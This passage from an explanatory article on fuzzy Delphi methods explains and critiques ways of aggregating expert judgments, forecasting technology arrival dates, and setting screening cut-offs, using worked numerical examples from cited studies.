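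The weights exclude a lone dissenter's answer and give the "very high" expert only one twelfth of the total weight instead of one fifth. Wagner, Miller and colleagues report in *From Interval-Valued Data to General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets* that, in their experience of real surveys, it is often hard to tell whether an outlying answer is bad data or a valid minority view, perhaps a new insight. The organisers of the RAND forecast dealt with this by asking people with unusual answers to explain them.

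It can make sense to distrust outliers when experts have something to gain. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, a 2023 paper, gives less weight to experts whose judgments lie far from the mean, to limit manipulation. This would reduce the influence of a panellist who rates a technology far above the others because they sell it, but also of one who rates it far below the others because only they have tried to build it. The paper also offers weights based on consistency, which can be checked without looking at anyone else's answers. For example, an expert is inconsistent if they judge A twice as important as B, B twice as important as C, and A equal to C.

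Some researchers remove dissenters outright. Lukovac and Popović (2018), in *Fuzzy Delphi Approach to Defining a Cycle for Assessing the Performance*, asked 20 experts whether the army should assess its drivers every 3, 6 or 12 months. Sixteen strongly favoured 12 months, and nobody changed their answer in the third round. The standard deviation for the 12-month option was 38 percent of the mean, above the study's 30 percent limit for homogeneity. The researchers then eliminated the four experts who disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 9, the group's answer for 12 months rose from (6.28, 7.54, 7.85) to (7.5, 9, 9), and the standard deviation fell to 8 percent of the mean.

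The appearance of agreement depended on the deletion, but the recommendation did not, because the 12-month option already led beforehand. Two of the four ranked fourth and fifth out of 20 on the study's measure of competence, so the four were not the panel's weakest members.

### Vagueness and disagreement in one triangle

A fuzzy number is supposed to record how vague an expert's answer is, which is separate from how much the experts' answers differ from one another. Wagner and colleagues object that most methods for turning survey answers into fuzzy sets merge the two in one model. The rules above also do this, in different ways.

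If four experts all choose "medium", the arithmetic mean of their answers is (0.25, 0.5, 0.75). The mean is the same if two choose "low" and two choose "high", although nobody on that panel rated the technology as medium. Similarity weighting gives the same triangle again, because in an evenly split panel every expert has the same average agreement with the others. Hsu and Chen prove that under their rule the area of the group's fuzzy number is a weighted average of the individual areas. They regard this as reasonable, but it means that the width does not reflect how much the experts disagree. In the five-expert example, the arithmetic mean is 0.45 wide, slightly narrower than a single "high", even though one expert's triangle does not overlap any of the other four.

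The min-max rule produces a wider triangle when experts disagree, and for the split panel it gives (0, 0.43, 1). But it would give the same triangle for a panel of four equally unsure experts who each drew (0, 0.43, 1). A planner ought to respond differently to the two situations, because more research might help experts who are all unsure, whereas experts who are confident and opposed need to explain their reasoning to each other.

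How a wide triangle should be interpreted also depends on the question. *How to Fuse Expert Knowledge*, by Servin, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, starts with plain ranges. If two experts' ranges overlap, it takes the overlap. If they don't, it assumes that at least one expert is right and takes both ranges together. For fuzzy answers, which can be partly consistent, it proposes a mixture of the two rules. Anna expected her battery in 4 to 18 years, and Ben in 2 to 10. If both are right about the limits, the battery will arrive in 4 to 10 years, so Ben's answer narrows the forecast. The min-max rule instead gives 2 to 18 years, a wider range than Anna's alone.

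Taking the part common to all the experts' ranges suits a question with one true answer, provided the ranges are trustworthy. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, as Ellerby and colleagues found with dice, so a single overconfident expert could exclude the true date. This method suits ratings of importance less well, because two experts may weigh the same facts differently without either being wrong.

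### Disagreement as a fuzzy priority

Meixner, Hackl and Haas (2020), in *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities*, deliberately used fuzzy numbers to represent disagreement among experts. Eight experts from food production, farming, non-governmental organisations, government and science had weighted criteria for the sustainability of palm oil. Each expert's weights were ordinary numbers. For each criterion, Meixner and colleagues formed a triangular fuzzy number from the lowest, mean and highest weights. The weights for ecological criteria ranged from 0.22 to 0.69 with a mean of 0.45, giving the triangle (0.22, 0.45, 0.69).

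The aim was to show the whole range of opinion in a dispute where consensus could not be reached. Representatives of non-governmental organisations gave environmental criteria considerably more weight than food producers did, and an average would have hidden this difference. The width of the combined answer reflects only disagreement between the experts, because their individual answers contained no vagueness.

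The triangle, however, represents the experts' opinions poorly. One expert gave ecological criteria a weight of 0.22 and another gave them 0.69. These are the ends of the triangle, where membership is 0, so the fuzzy number excludes both views from the group's opinion. The problem is worse for the criterion "basic needs", which covers access to water, housing and sanitation and has the triangle (0.50, 0.68, 0.88). Three of the eight experts gave it 0.50, which has membership 0. Nobody gave it 0.68, which has membership 1, and the nearest answer was 0.75.

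Meixner and colleagues then multiplied these triangles by scores for three oils, adding up over the criteria.

| Oil | Fuzzy priority | Priority from ordinary averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional palm oil | (0.06, 0.22, 0.53) | 0.21 |
| Certified palm oil | (0.10, 0.36, 0.89) | 0.36 |
| Rapeseed oil | (0.13, 0.42, 0.97) | 0.43 |

From the heavy overlap, they concluded that certified palm oil had a good chance of deserving a better rating than rapeseed oil, and that even conventional palm oil was "partly better evaluated" than the other two. Their published figures contradict this. Certified palm oil scores at least as well as conventional palm oil on all eleven sub-criteria, so no weights could put conventional palm oil ahead of it. The experts disagreed about the criteria, but applying each expert's weights to the scores puts rapeseed oil first in all eight rankings. Its lead over certified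 palm oil ranges from 0.004 to 0.105, and rounding could reverse the smallest lead.

The triangles overlap because the top corner for each oil uses the highest weight any expert gave each criterion, and the bottom corner uses the lowest. Comparing the top of one triangle with the bottom of another therefore assumes that ecological criteria weigh 0.69 for one oil and 0.22 for the other. The highest weights for the three main criteria also add up to 1.62, although every expert's weights add up to about 1. Meixner and colleagues concede that ordinary averaging is better for making a decision and recommend their method for opening a discussion. The eight rankings would have been more useful for that purpose than the three triangles.

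### Weights for expertise

Researchers often address the faults of equal weighting by giving better experts more weight. In Fujita and Smarandache's general scheme for fuzzy decisions with several experts, each expert has a weight between 0 and 1, and the researcher uses these weights to combine the fuzzy evaluations. Hsu and Chen's formula also allows for differences in importance. An expert's final weight is β × importance + (1 − β) × agreement, where the researcher picks β from 0 to 1. With equal importance and β = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. With β = 0.4, the value in one of their examples, the "low" expert regains a weight of 0.08 and the panel's centroid is 0.73.

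Weighting answers by expertise can give a well-informed minority more influence on the result. If the "low" expert is the only one who has worked with the technology and gets a weight of 0.4, with 0.15 for each of the others, the weighted mean is (0.34, 0.59, 0.80) and the centroid falls from 0.68 to 0.58. Nearly equal weights barely change the result. In Lukovac and Popović's study, the weights lay between 0.0455 and 0.0582, and equal weights would have changed the group's answer for 12 months only from (6.28, 7.54, 7.85) to (6.30, 7.58, 7.88).

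It is difficult to know which experts are better. *Evaluation of Heterogeneous Levels of Expertise in Expert Risk Assessment in Construction* (Monzer, Siraj and Fayek, 2017) compares five ways of setting the experts' weights.

| Source of the weights | Drawback according to Monzer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A moderator assigns them | Quick, but subjective and open to bias |
| The consistency of each expert's answers | Needs several rounds, and a dissenter may feel obliged to give way |
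| A fuzzy expert system, a set of if-then rules about qualifications | The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs |
| Utility functions for each qualification | Workable only with a few qualifications |
| The analytic hierarchy process | Forces vague judgments into exact numbers |

One proposal weights experts using a fuzzy analytic hierarchy process, with 36 sub-criteria in seven groups such as experience, knowledge and reputation. The sub-criteria include years of work, awards, the number of employees the expert supervises and the expert's rating of their own expertise. Unlike a moderator's private judgment, this method lets others inspect how the weights were chosen, but somebody still has to make the subjective decision of how much an award counts against a year of experience. Some sub-criteria measure seniority, and others cover matters such as teamwork, ethics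 and safety. None records how often the expert's past forecasts came true, though one covers how consistent and reasonable earlier decisions were. Another measures how conservative the expert tends to be about risk, so an expert's influence would depend partly on the sort of answer they usually give.

Weighting answers by expertise also conflicts with the anonymity of the Delphi method, which is meant to keep rank from influencing the result. Hsu and Chen's examples of people who deserve more weight include a company's executive manager and a nation's president. Giving them more weight lets rank influence the result again, where the panellists cannot see it.

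### Weights for position

Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, proposed a different sort of weight. An ordered weighted average sorts the answers from highest to lowest and then attaches the weights to the places in the order:

- result = w₁ × (highest answer) + w₂ × (second highest) + … + wₙ × (lowest), where the weights add up to 1.

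The weights attach to the content of an opinion, not its source, according to *Driving Style Recognition Using Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Inference System and Multiple Experts* (2021). Yager devised the method for combining criteria. At one extreme, an option must satisfy all the criteria; at the other, it need satisfy only one. Other weights fall in between. When the method combines experts' ratings instead of criteria, the first extreme gives the lowest rating and the second gives the highest. Researchers can also derive the weights from a phrase such as "most of the experts".

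| Weights from highest to lowest | Result for the five experts | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (maximum) | (0.75, 1, 1) | 0.92 |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 ("olympic") | (0.5, 0.75, 1) | 0.75 |
| 0.2 each (arithmetic mean) | (0.45, 0.70, 0.90) | 0.68 |
| 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 (cautious) | (0.38, 0.63, 0.85) | 0.62 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (minimum) | (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |

The olympic weights drop the highest and lowest answers, so they remove the dissenter just as similarity weighting does. But their rule is explicit, and it also removes the greatest enthusiast. They cannot produce the reversal described above, since raising one answer never lowers an ordered average of ordinary numbers. The cautious weights suit a planner who would rather miss a good technology than fund a bad one. No set of weights is correct in itself, because each reflects an attitude to risk, so the researcher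 ought to choose the weights before seeing the answers.

Fuzzy numbers do not always have an obvious order. For example, (0.1, 0.7, 0.8) has a higher peak than (0.5, 0.6, 1) but a lower centroid, 0.53 against 0.70. Merigó Lindahl and Casanovas Ramón, in *Using Fuzzy Numbers and OWA Operators in the Weighted Average*, recommend comparing the peaks first and breaking ties with an average. They also blend the two sorts of weight, with a share β for position and 1 − β for the importance of each source, and illustrate this with a choice between fiscal policies. The blend lets a planner be cautious and also favour the better-informed experts, but someone has to choose β.

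### Keeping the answers visible

Researchers can keep more of the answers if they don't reduce them to a single triangle. In the simplest version, which Ellerby and colleagues used, a value's membership is the share of experts whose range contains it. With triangles, the researcher averages the heights at each point instead of averaging the corners. For the five experts, this gives a shape with two humps. One rises to 0.6 at the value 0.75, where three of the five triangles peak, and the other rises to 0.2 at 0.25, the dissenter's peak. Between them, at 0.5, the height is 0. The shape shows how unevenly the panel split.

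Wagner and colleagues separate vagueness from disagreement using general type-2 fuzzy sets, which attach a second degree to each degree of membership. Their method uses ranges collected in surveys. The first degree can show how far one expert's repeated answers agree, and the second shows how many experts share that view. If the method were applied to the five triangles, the value 0.75 would have membership 1 with a second degree of 0.6, because it fully fits the answers of three of the five experts. The method removes no outliers in advance and assumes no particular shape for the fuzzy sets, though a researcher who knows that some data are bad can still remove them.

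A planner ranking forty technologies cannot compare forty such shapes by eye, so someone eventually has to condense them. In *Interval Agreement Weighted Average*, Zhao, Wagner and colleagues propose a way to do this that keeps a split in the panel visible. They slice the pooled shape at each level of agreement and average the slices, giving more weight to those with higher agreement. Their example has three answers, 6 to 8, 6 to 7 and 1 to 3. Averaging the endpoints gives 4.33 to 6, which only just reaches the two higher answers. Their method gives two ranges, 6.00 to 7.33 and 4.35 to 5.68.

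The first of these ranges represents the two answers that agree. The second lies entirely between 3 and 6, where there was no answer, because the calculation averages the outlying answer with the majority's. The two ranges do show that the panel was divided, but the second misplaces the minority's view. The pooled shape from which they came places it correctly, with a height of one third from 1 to 3 and zero between 3 and 6.

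A more modest remedy is to report an ordinary average with a measure of agreement. *Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates*, a 2024 paper, holds that averaging is advisable only when the estimates are consistent enough, which implies checking consistency before combining them. *Contextual Intelligent Decisions* (2022), a study of how to assess commercial drivers fairly, measures agreement between professions by dividing shared area by joint area, the formula that Hsu and Chen use. It reports this figure without using it to weight anyone, and it keeps outliers because they may hold rich information. For the five experts, such a report would give the mean of 0.68 and the tally of three "high", one "very high" and one "low", with the reason given by the expert who answered "low".

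## Forecasting when a technology will arrive

The early fuzzy Delphi methods were designed to forecast dates, which need no linguistic scale. Kaufmann and Gupta's procedure and the two algorithms of Ishikawa et al. produce these forecasts in quite different ways.

### Averaging three dates

Kaufmann and Gupta kept the repeated rounds of the ordinary Delphi method. Khatun and Hossain's *Mathematically forecasting for generalized business by using fuzzy trapezoidal numbers* (2021) sets out the procedure in four steps, following a textbook by Bojadziev and Bojadziev.

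1. Each expert gives an earliest, a most plausible and a latest date for the event. These are the corners of a triangular fuzzy number.
2. The moderator averages the answers corner by corner, subtracts each expert's dates from the average, and sends the differences back to that expert.
3. The experts submit new dates and the moderator averages again. The rounds go on until two successive averages are "reasonably close".
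4. If important new information turns up later, the moderator can reopen the forecast in the same way.

In the textbook's example, 15 computer experts with equal weight estimate when a "cognitive information processing computer" will be technically feasible. A positive figure in the feedback column means the expert's date was earlier than the panel's average.

| Expert | First answer | Feedback | Second answer |
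|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1995, 2003, 2020 | 5, 4, −6 | 1996, 2004, 2018 |
| 2 | 1997, 2004, 2010 | 3, 3, 4 | 1997, 2004, 2011 |
| 3 | 2000, 2005, 2010 | 0, 2, 4 | 2000, 2005, 2011 |
| 4 | 1998, 2003, 2008 | 2, 4, 6 | 1998, 2003, 2010 |
| 5 | 2000, 2005, 2015 | 0, 2, −1 | 2000, 2005, 2015 |
| 6 | 1995, 2010, 2015 | 5, −3, −1 | 1997, 2009, 2015 |
| 7 | 2010, 2018, 2020 | −10, −11, −6 | 2005, 2015, 2016 |
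| 8 | 1995, 2007, 2013 | 5, 0, 1 | 1996, 2007, 2013 |
| 9 | 1995, 2002, 2007 | 5, 5, 7 | 1997, 2004, 2010 |
| 10 | 2008, 2009, 2020 | −8, −2, −6 | 2004, 2009, 2017 |
| 11 | 2010, 2020, 2024 | −10, −13, −10 | 2004, 2015, 2016 |
| 12 | 1996, 2002, 2006 | 4, 5, 8 | 1996, 2004, 2006 |
| 13 | 1998, 2006, 2010 | 2, 1, 4 | 1998, 2006, 2010 |
| 14 | 1997, 2005, 2012 | 3, 2, 2 | 1997, 2004, 2012 |
| 15 | 2002, 2010, 2020 | −2, −3, −6 | 2001, 2009, 2015 |

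(Khatun and Hossain print 2015 as expert 7's first latest date, which would come before that expert's most plausible date. Their column total and their feedback figures both require 2020.)

The first-round answers average (1999.7, 2007.3, 2014.0), which the moderator rounds to (2000, 2007, 2014) before working out the feedback. Experts 7 and 11 are furthest from the average, and both change their answers considerably in the second round. The new average is (1999.1, 2006.9, 2013.0), so the corners shift by 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0 years. The manager in the example considers this close enough, stops the process and accepts (1999, 2007, 2013). Khatun and Hossain take this to mean that the invention will happen between 1999 and 2013.

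The moderator takes three ordinary averages, so fuzzy sets don't change the numbers, just as with Anna's and Ben's dates. They matter only if someone later looks up the membership of a particular year or takes an alpha-cut, such as 2003 to 2010 at the level 0.5.

The stopping rule is weak too. If every expert moved halfway towards the average, the average would not change, so the moderator would stop even if the experts were still far apart. In the example, all but one of the changes are towards the average. In the second round, the standard deviation of the most plausible dates falls from 5.3 to 3.7 years, but the width of the average triangle falls only from 14.3 to 13.9 years.

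The moderator also has to define "reasonably close" with a number. *Optimizing emergency shutdown system inspection, testing, and maintenance*, a fuzzy Delphi study of safety equipment, required the averages of two consecutive rounds to differ by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dates have no fixed scale. A one-year shift is large for a product due in three years but trivial for one due in forty, so the moderator has to set the limit for each question.

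The accepted range describes the panel poorly. Only expert 3 gave a second-round range that fits inside 1999 to 2013. Nine experts thought the computer could come before 1999, and seven thought it might come after 2013. Experts 7 and 11 still considered 2015 the most plausible year, which has a membership of zero in the panel's triangle.

### Where two curves cross

Ishikawa and colleagues defined two membership functions to capture the experts' first intuition without feedback. One represents the period in which the event is attainable "with a high degree", and its curve rises over the years. The other represents the period in which the event is unattainable to a high degree, and its curve falls. The max-min method takes the lower of the two curves in each year and finds the year in which this lower value is highest, which is where the curves cross.

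For example, we can use the textbook panel's first answers to define a year's "unattainable" degree as the share of experts whose earliest date is after that year, and its "attainable" degree as the share whose latest date is that year or earlier.

| Year | Unattainable | Attainable | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2007 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2008 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
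| 2010 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

With straight lines between the yearly values, the curves cross midway between 2007 and 2008, at a height of 0.17. This date is almost the same as the panel's average, but it depends on only six experts. Experts 4, 9 and 12 gave the earliest "latest" dates, and experts 7, 10 and 11 the latest "earliest" dates. Any of the other nine could have moved all three dates by a year without changing the result.

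The curves cross at a height above zero only if some experts think the event must already have happened while others think it is still impossible, so a high crossing is a sign of conflict. There is no such crossing in the second round, because every expert's range includes the whole period from 2005 to 2006, and no expert thinks the computer is impossible after 2005 or certain before 2006. The natural forecast is then this shared period, which is the gap between the curves.

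Ishikawa and colleagues compared their new methods with an ordinary Delphi survey and concluded that the methods looked valid but needed more examination. The comparison used only two test questions. A forecast that agrees with Delphi is also only as good as Delphi, and a comparison made before the event can't show which forecast is more accurate. The researchers suggested that using both new methods together with the traditional one might be the most effective. That may well be right, but an organiser who does this still has to run the repeated survey and loses the savings in time and money.

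### Weights for groups of experts

Their other algorithm uses a fuzzy integral, a way of averaging that accounts for how the sources overlap. It has a weight for every possible group of experts, whereas an ordinary weighted average has one weight for each expert. The set of these group weights is a fuzzy measure. Under the usual rules, the whole panel has weight 1, an empty group has weight 0, and adding a member never lowers a group's weight.

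The name "fuzzy measure" is a little misleading. Takahagi (2010) notes in *Fuzzy Measures and Fuzzy Integral Models* that these models differ somewhat from what people usually mean by fuzzy theory, and guesses that the word "fuzzy" stuck because the values lie between 0 and 1 or because fuzzy researchers opened up the field. Others call fuzzy measures non-additive measures or capacities.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and a third expert, Clara, each say how far they think a new battery will be attainable within eight years, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna and Ben work in the same laboratory and know much the same things, while Clara works elsewhere. The forecaster chooses these weights:

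| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Any one expert | 0.4 |
| Anna and Ben | 0.5 |
| Anna and Clara, or Ben and Clara | 0.8 |
| All three | 1 |

Two forms of the integral are common. Both start by sorting the answers from highest to lowest, as h₁, h₂ and h₃. Let w₁ be the weight of the expert with the highest answer, w₂ the weight of the pair with the two highest answers, and w₃ the weight of all three, which is 1.

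- Choquet integral = (h₁ − h₂) × w₁ + (h₂ − h₃) × w₂ + h₃ × w₃
- Sugeno integral = the largest of min(h₁, w₁), min(h₂, w₂) and min(h₃, w₃)

If Ben answers 0.9, Anna 0.6 and Clara 0.3, the Choquet integral is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.57. The Sugeno integral is the largest of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.5. If Anna and Clara swap answers, the two most optimistic people are from different laboratories, so the weight of the pair rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the integrals rise to 0.66 and 0.6. The plain average is 0.6 both times. The fuzzy integrals are higher when the optimism comes from two independent sources, which is sensible. To forecast a period, the forecaster repeats the calculation for each year and finds when the combined degree becomes high enough.

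The weights can also reflect expertise. For instance, any group that includes the one person who has built such a battery can get a high weight. But three experts need six weights besides the two fixed ones, and 15 experts need 32,766. Takahagi describes ways to obtain them with less work, such as estimating them from data, as in a regression, or using a "lambda" measure, which derives the weight of every group from the individual weights and a single parameter. But because the three experts in the example have equal individual weights, a lambda measure would give all three pairs the same weight, and the weights would no longer reflect that Anna and Ben are colleagues and Clara is not.

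### What later versions change

Khatun and Hossain's own contribution was to ask each expert for four dates instead of three. The two middle dates mark a most plausible period, which replaces the single most plausible date, so each answer becomes a trapezoid instead of a triangle. For the same 15 experts, the second-round average changes from (1999, 2007, 2013) to (1999, 2007, 2009, 2013). Khatun and Hossain conclude that trapezoids give better results because they are more general than triangles.

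A more general shape can describe more kinds of answer, but it gives a better forecast only if the experts have information to express with the extra date. In the second round, expert 11's most plausible period ends in 2017, a year after the latest possible date, and averaging the answers hides this error. Khatun and Hossain also interpret the flat top as the period in which a business will run well, although the question was about when an invention would arrive.

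Other variants change the feedback or the questionnaire. Kim and Choi (1996), in *An Establishment of the Forecasting System for General Index*, programmed the procedure and included two measures of how far apart fuzzy answers lie, a dissemblance index and a fuzzy distance. *德菲法與模糊德菲法之比較研究* (*A Study Comparing the Delphi Method and Fuzzy Delphi Method*, 2007) had experts draw their own membership functions and compared them with answers to a conventional questionnaire on the same items. The drawn answers produced a narrower range of consensus, which the study presents as evidence for the fuzzy version. However, it did not test whether the narrower range still contained the true value, which is necessary for it to be better.

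Many later studies described as fuzzy Delphi do not forecast dates. *Prediction of Construction Cost for Field Canals Improvement Projects in Egypt* (2019) cites Ishikawa and colleagues' paper for a procedure in which experts assess cost factors in words and the researcher defuzzifies the result. Rettenmeier and colleagues had their panel score eight ways of taking batteries apart, rather than estimate when each would arrive. The earlier fuzzy Delphi studies they list also assess technologies on economic, technological, environmental or social grounds.

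### How likely is each year?

The final triangle gives each year a degree of membership, not a probability. A membership of 1 for 2007 does not mean that the computer will certainly arrive in 2007. The memberships of the years in (1999, 2007, 2013) add up to 7, whereas probabilities for separate years can add up to at most 1.

A planner who wants to know the probability that the computer will exist by 2010, for example, has to convert the triangular fuzzy number, and there is more than one way to do it.

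- **Rescaling.** Divide the height of the triangle by 7, so that its area is 1, and treat it as a probability distribution. The area to the right of 2010 is 3² / (14 × 6) = 0.11, so the chance is 89 percent.
- **Possibility theory.** Assume that each alpha-cut contains the true date with a probability of at least 1 − alpha. The cut at 0.5 runs from 2003 to 2010, so the chance is at least 50 percent and may be anything up to 100.

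*Hybrid Method For Forecasting A Steel Mill's Sales* (Rebiasz, 2007) converts triangles from a fuzzy Delphi panel into probability distributions, so the conversion is possible. But the experts' answers provide no basis for choosing 89 percent over "at least 50", and the planner might well act differently on the two. This is because the questionnaire did not say how sure the experts should be of a "latest" date, so one may have named a year by which the computer was nearly certain and another a year by which it was merely probable. Some of the RAND panels avoided this problem by giving 90 percent dates.

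*Methods for Measuring the Consensus in the Delphi Forecasts* (1973), a Japanese paper on technological and social forecasts, points out that the experts' opinions are spread over many years although the event happens only once. However well the dates are worded, the spread describes the experts. The paper argues that consensus could still indicate how probable a national decision was, because hundreds of people in influential positions took part in the Japanese forecasts and their opinions could be a leading factor in such decisions. That argument has some force for a national survey of people who help to set budgets, but almost none for 15 computer experts estimating when someone else will invent a machine.

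### A panel in two camps

The average works worst when the experts disagree about something specific. Suppose 15 experts date a new kind of reactor. Eight think existing materials will do and answer (2028, 2030, 2032), while seven think it needs a new alloy and answer (2046, 2050, 2054). The average is (2036, 2039, 2042), a range in which no expert thinks the reactor could arrive. The triangle is about six years wide, narrower than each of the seven later answers, so a reader who sees only the result would take it for a confident forecast.

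Another round may make this worse. The moderator tells the optimists that they are about nine years too early and the pessimists that they are about eleven years too late. If both groups adjust their estimates a little in response, they move towards 2039, a date that neither group has an argument for. The moderator needs to find out whether the alloy is necessary, but the three averages will not prompt that question.

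The curves of the max-min method would show the split. Between 2032 and 2046, eight of the 15 experts think the reactor must have arrived and seven think it is still impossible, so the lower of the two curves stays at 0.47 for the whole period. Reporting only the year in which the curves cross would hide this disagreement.

A table of distances between experts would also show which groups have similar forecasts. Khatun and Hossain recommend a 15-by-15 table and refer to Kaufmann and Gupta for a distance formula. A simple distance is the average gap between the corresponding corners of two forecasts, which Chen's measure of agreement uses. In the first round of the textbook example, experts 7 and 11 are 2 years apart, while experts 7 and 3 are 11.5 years apart. Experts 7 and 11, the two outliers, therefore form a pair, and their shared reason may be worth hearing.

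### Averages or medians?

A moderator could skip the fuzzy numbers and publish the median of each of the three dates. The textbook panel allows a direct comparison.

| | Earliest | Most plausible | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, first round | 1999.7 | 2007.3 | 2014.0 |
| Average, second round | 1999.1 | 2006.9 | 2013.0 |
| Median, first round | 1998 | 2005 | 2013 |
| Median, second round | 1998 | 2005 | 2013 |

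The medians do not change between the rounds. The average puts the most plausible date about two years later than the median, mainly because of experts 7 and 11. The averaged triangle extends 8 years before its peak and 6 years after it, while the median triangle extends 7 years before and 8 after. Uncertainty about dates in the RAND forecast was greater on the late side, as in the median triangle.

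Medians can also handle an expert who answers "never", as some of the RAND automation panel did. A "never" can't be averaged, so the moderator must either drop it or invent a year for it. To find a median, the moderator can count it as later than every date, and the result is the same as if the expert had given a late date. If expert 11 had answered "never" to all three questions, the medians above would be the same.

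This may be one reason large surveys prefer medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave in surveys for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outdo human workers at every task, moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. A single year makes such a shift easy to follow, but it doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

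Medians do not solve the problem of the two camps. For the reactor they give (2028, 2030, 2032), which is the majority's answer and does not reflect the seven panel members who disagree. If one optimist changes sides, the median jumps by 20 years, while the average moves by little more than one year. The quartiles are a better guide. For the most plausible date they are 2030 and 2050, which shows that the panel has no common view.

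A triangle is useful when the date feeds into a further calculation. If design will take (3, 5, 9) years and testing (2, 4, 8), the total is (5, 9, 17). The total must lie between 5 and 17 years if both ranges hold. Both stages will rarely take their longest times if their delays are unrelated, so a calculation with probabilities would usually put most of the chance in a narrower range. The moderator can build the triangle from medians instead of averages, because the medians of the three dates are always in order if each expert's dates are. The moderator can therefore calculate with (1998, 2005, 2013) as a triangular fuzzy number and publish the quartiles of each date beside it.

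## Screening a long list of technologies or criteria

Most fuzzy Delphi studies today shorten a list instead of forecasting a date. Researchers collect candidate technologies, barriers or criteria from the literature, ask a panel to rate each one, and drop the weak ones before the more laborious steps. Liou and Vo (2026), in *A Novel Fuzzy Delphi DEMATEL-RANCOM Approach to Assess Root Causes*, started with 30 possible causes of accidents on building sites and wanted experts to judge how strongly each cause influences every other. This would have required 30 × 29 = 870 questions per expert, but screening reduced the list to six causes, so each expert answered 6 × 5 = 30.

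### A score and a cut-off

The simplest procedure combines the experts' ratings of an item into one triangular fuzzy number, takes its centroid as the item's score, and keeps the item if the score reaches the cut-off. The result can depend on the aggregation rule. In the earlier example with five experts (three "high", one "very high", one "low"), the technology scored 0.68 under the arithmetic mean and 0.55 under the min-max rule. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore keep it only under the arithmetic mean.

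Averaging fuzzy ratings with the arithmetic mean and then defuzzifying with the centroid gives the same score as a plain average of ordinary numbers, so agreement between fuzzy and ordinary screening is unsurprising. *Prediction of Construction Cost for Field Canals Improvement Projects in Egypt* selected the main cost drivers in two ways, with an ordinary Delphi survey and with fuzzy Delphi followed by fuzzy AHP, and describes the results as consistent.

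Liou and Vo object to the centroid because it can give the same value to triangles with different shapes, such as (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). They use a formula that treats the left and right sides of each triangle separately. But they apply it to each expert's rating before averaging, and the five words on their scale already have different centroids, so the formula only changes the number assigned to each word. "Important" becomes 0.69 instead of 0.70, "very important" 0.875 instead of 0.867, and "unimportant" 0.04 instead of 0.10.

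### Where to draw the line

In *Application of Fuzzy Delphi in the Selection of COPD Risk Factors*, ten experts rated 26 possible risk factors for chronic lung disease in steelworkers. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.5 because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1. But on their scale a unanimous "strongly disagree" scores 0.07 and a unanimous "strongly agree" scores 0.8, so the midpoint of the possible scores is 0.43. "Neutral" scores 0.4, so an item must average at least halfway between "neutral" and "agree" to be kept. On a symmetrical scale, where "neutral" scores 0.5, the same cut-off would keep an item that every expert rated "neutral".

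For example, if the five experts tick the corresponding boxes on the steelworkers' scale (three "agree", one "strongly agree", one "disagree"), the score is 0.56 instead of 0.68. A cut-off of 0.6 then drops the technology even under the arithmetic mean.

Shahriar and colleagues used the average score of the whole list as the cutoff instead of choosing a number. Their 16 barriers to networked sensors and machines averaged 7.12 out of 10, so they kept 11 and dropped 5. An average adapts to the scale, but whether an item is kept then depends on the other items in the list. Two of the barriers scored only 3.89. Without those two, the average would have been 7.59, and a barrier that was kept with a score of 7.41 would have been dropped. Keeping that barrier also depended on the min-max rule, because with arithmetic means it scores 7.25, just below the list average of 7.26.

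A cutoff at the average also removes something from nearly every list, however good the items are. Liou and Vo object instead that it removes too little from a long list. They keep the top fifth of the items, citing the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80 percent of effects come from 20 percent of causes. Their published scores can be used to compare the possible rules.

| Rule | Causes kept out of 30 | Questions per expert in the next step |
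|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.5 | 17 | 272 |
| At least the list's average, 0.524 | 14 | 182 |
| At least 0.6 | 9 | 72 |
| At least 0.7 | 7 | 42 |
| Top fifth | 6 | 30 |

The top-fifth rule lets researchers work out the experts' workload in advance, but its theoretical basis is weak. Liou and Vo describe the six causes as responsible for about 80 percent of accidents, but their five experts rated importance, and nobody counted accidents by cause. The six causes received 31 percent of the total score. The company in the case study recorded far fewer injuries after acting on the findings, with major injuries falling from 16 a year to 4. This suggests the six causes were worth tackling, though without a comparison site it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the method.

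Cutting the list at the widest gap in the scores, between 0.726 and 0.613, would keep the seventh cause, workers' unsteady mental well-being, which the top-fifth rule excludes. Further down, five causes score between 0.559 and 0.561, so any cut-off in that range would separate items that the panel rated almost equally. In a panel of five, one expert who changes a rating from "important" to "very important" raises the item's score by 0.04, and "lack of experience" missed the list's average by only 0.002.

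Researchers can set a cut-off score such as 0.5, or a share to keep such as the top fifth, before they see any answers. If the cut-off is the list's average score, they can set only the rule in advance. A researcher who sees the scores first can move the cut-off to save a favourite item. Reporting a cut-off in the methods section does not show that it was set in advance, since people write methods sections after the survey. *How to determine the critical ratios for fuzzy delphi method?* (Lin, 2020) focuses on how to choose the cut-off and connects this choice with Six Sigma, an approach to quality control in manufacturing.

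### Two triangles for each item

A more elaborate procedure asks each expert for two numbers per item, the lowest and the highest importance that the expert would accept. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Improving Green Open Spaces in Old Downtown Residential Communities*, who used fuzzy Delphi to screen 23 features of green spaces for older residents, credit it to Zheng Cangbin. The researcher builds two triangles:

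- the conservative triangle (C_L, C_M, C_U) from the smallest, the geometric mean and the largest of the low numbers;
- the optimistic triangle (O_L, O_M, O_U) from the high numbers in the same way.

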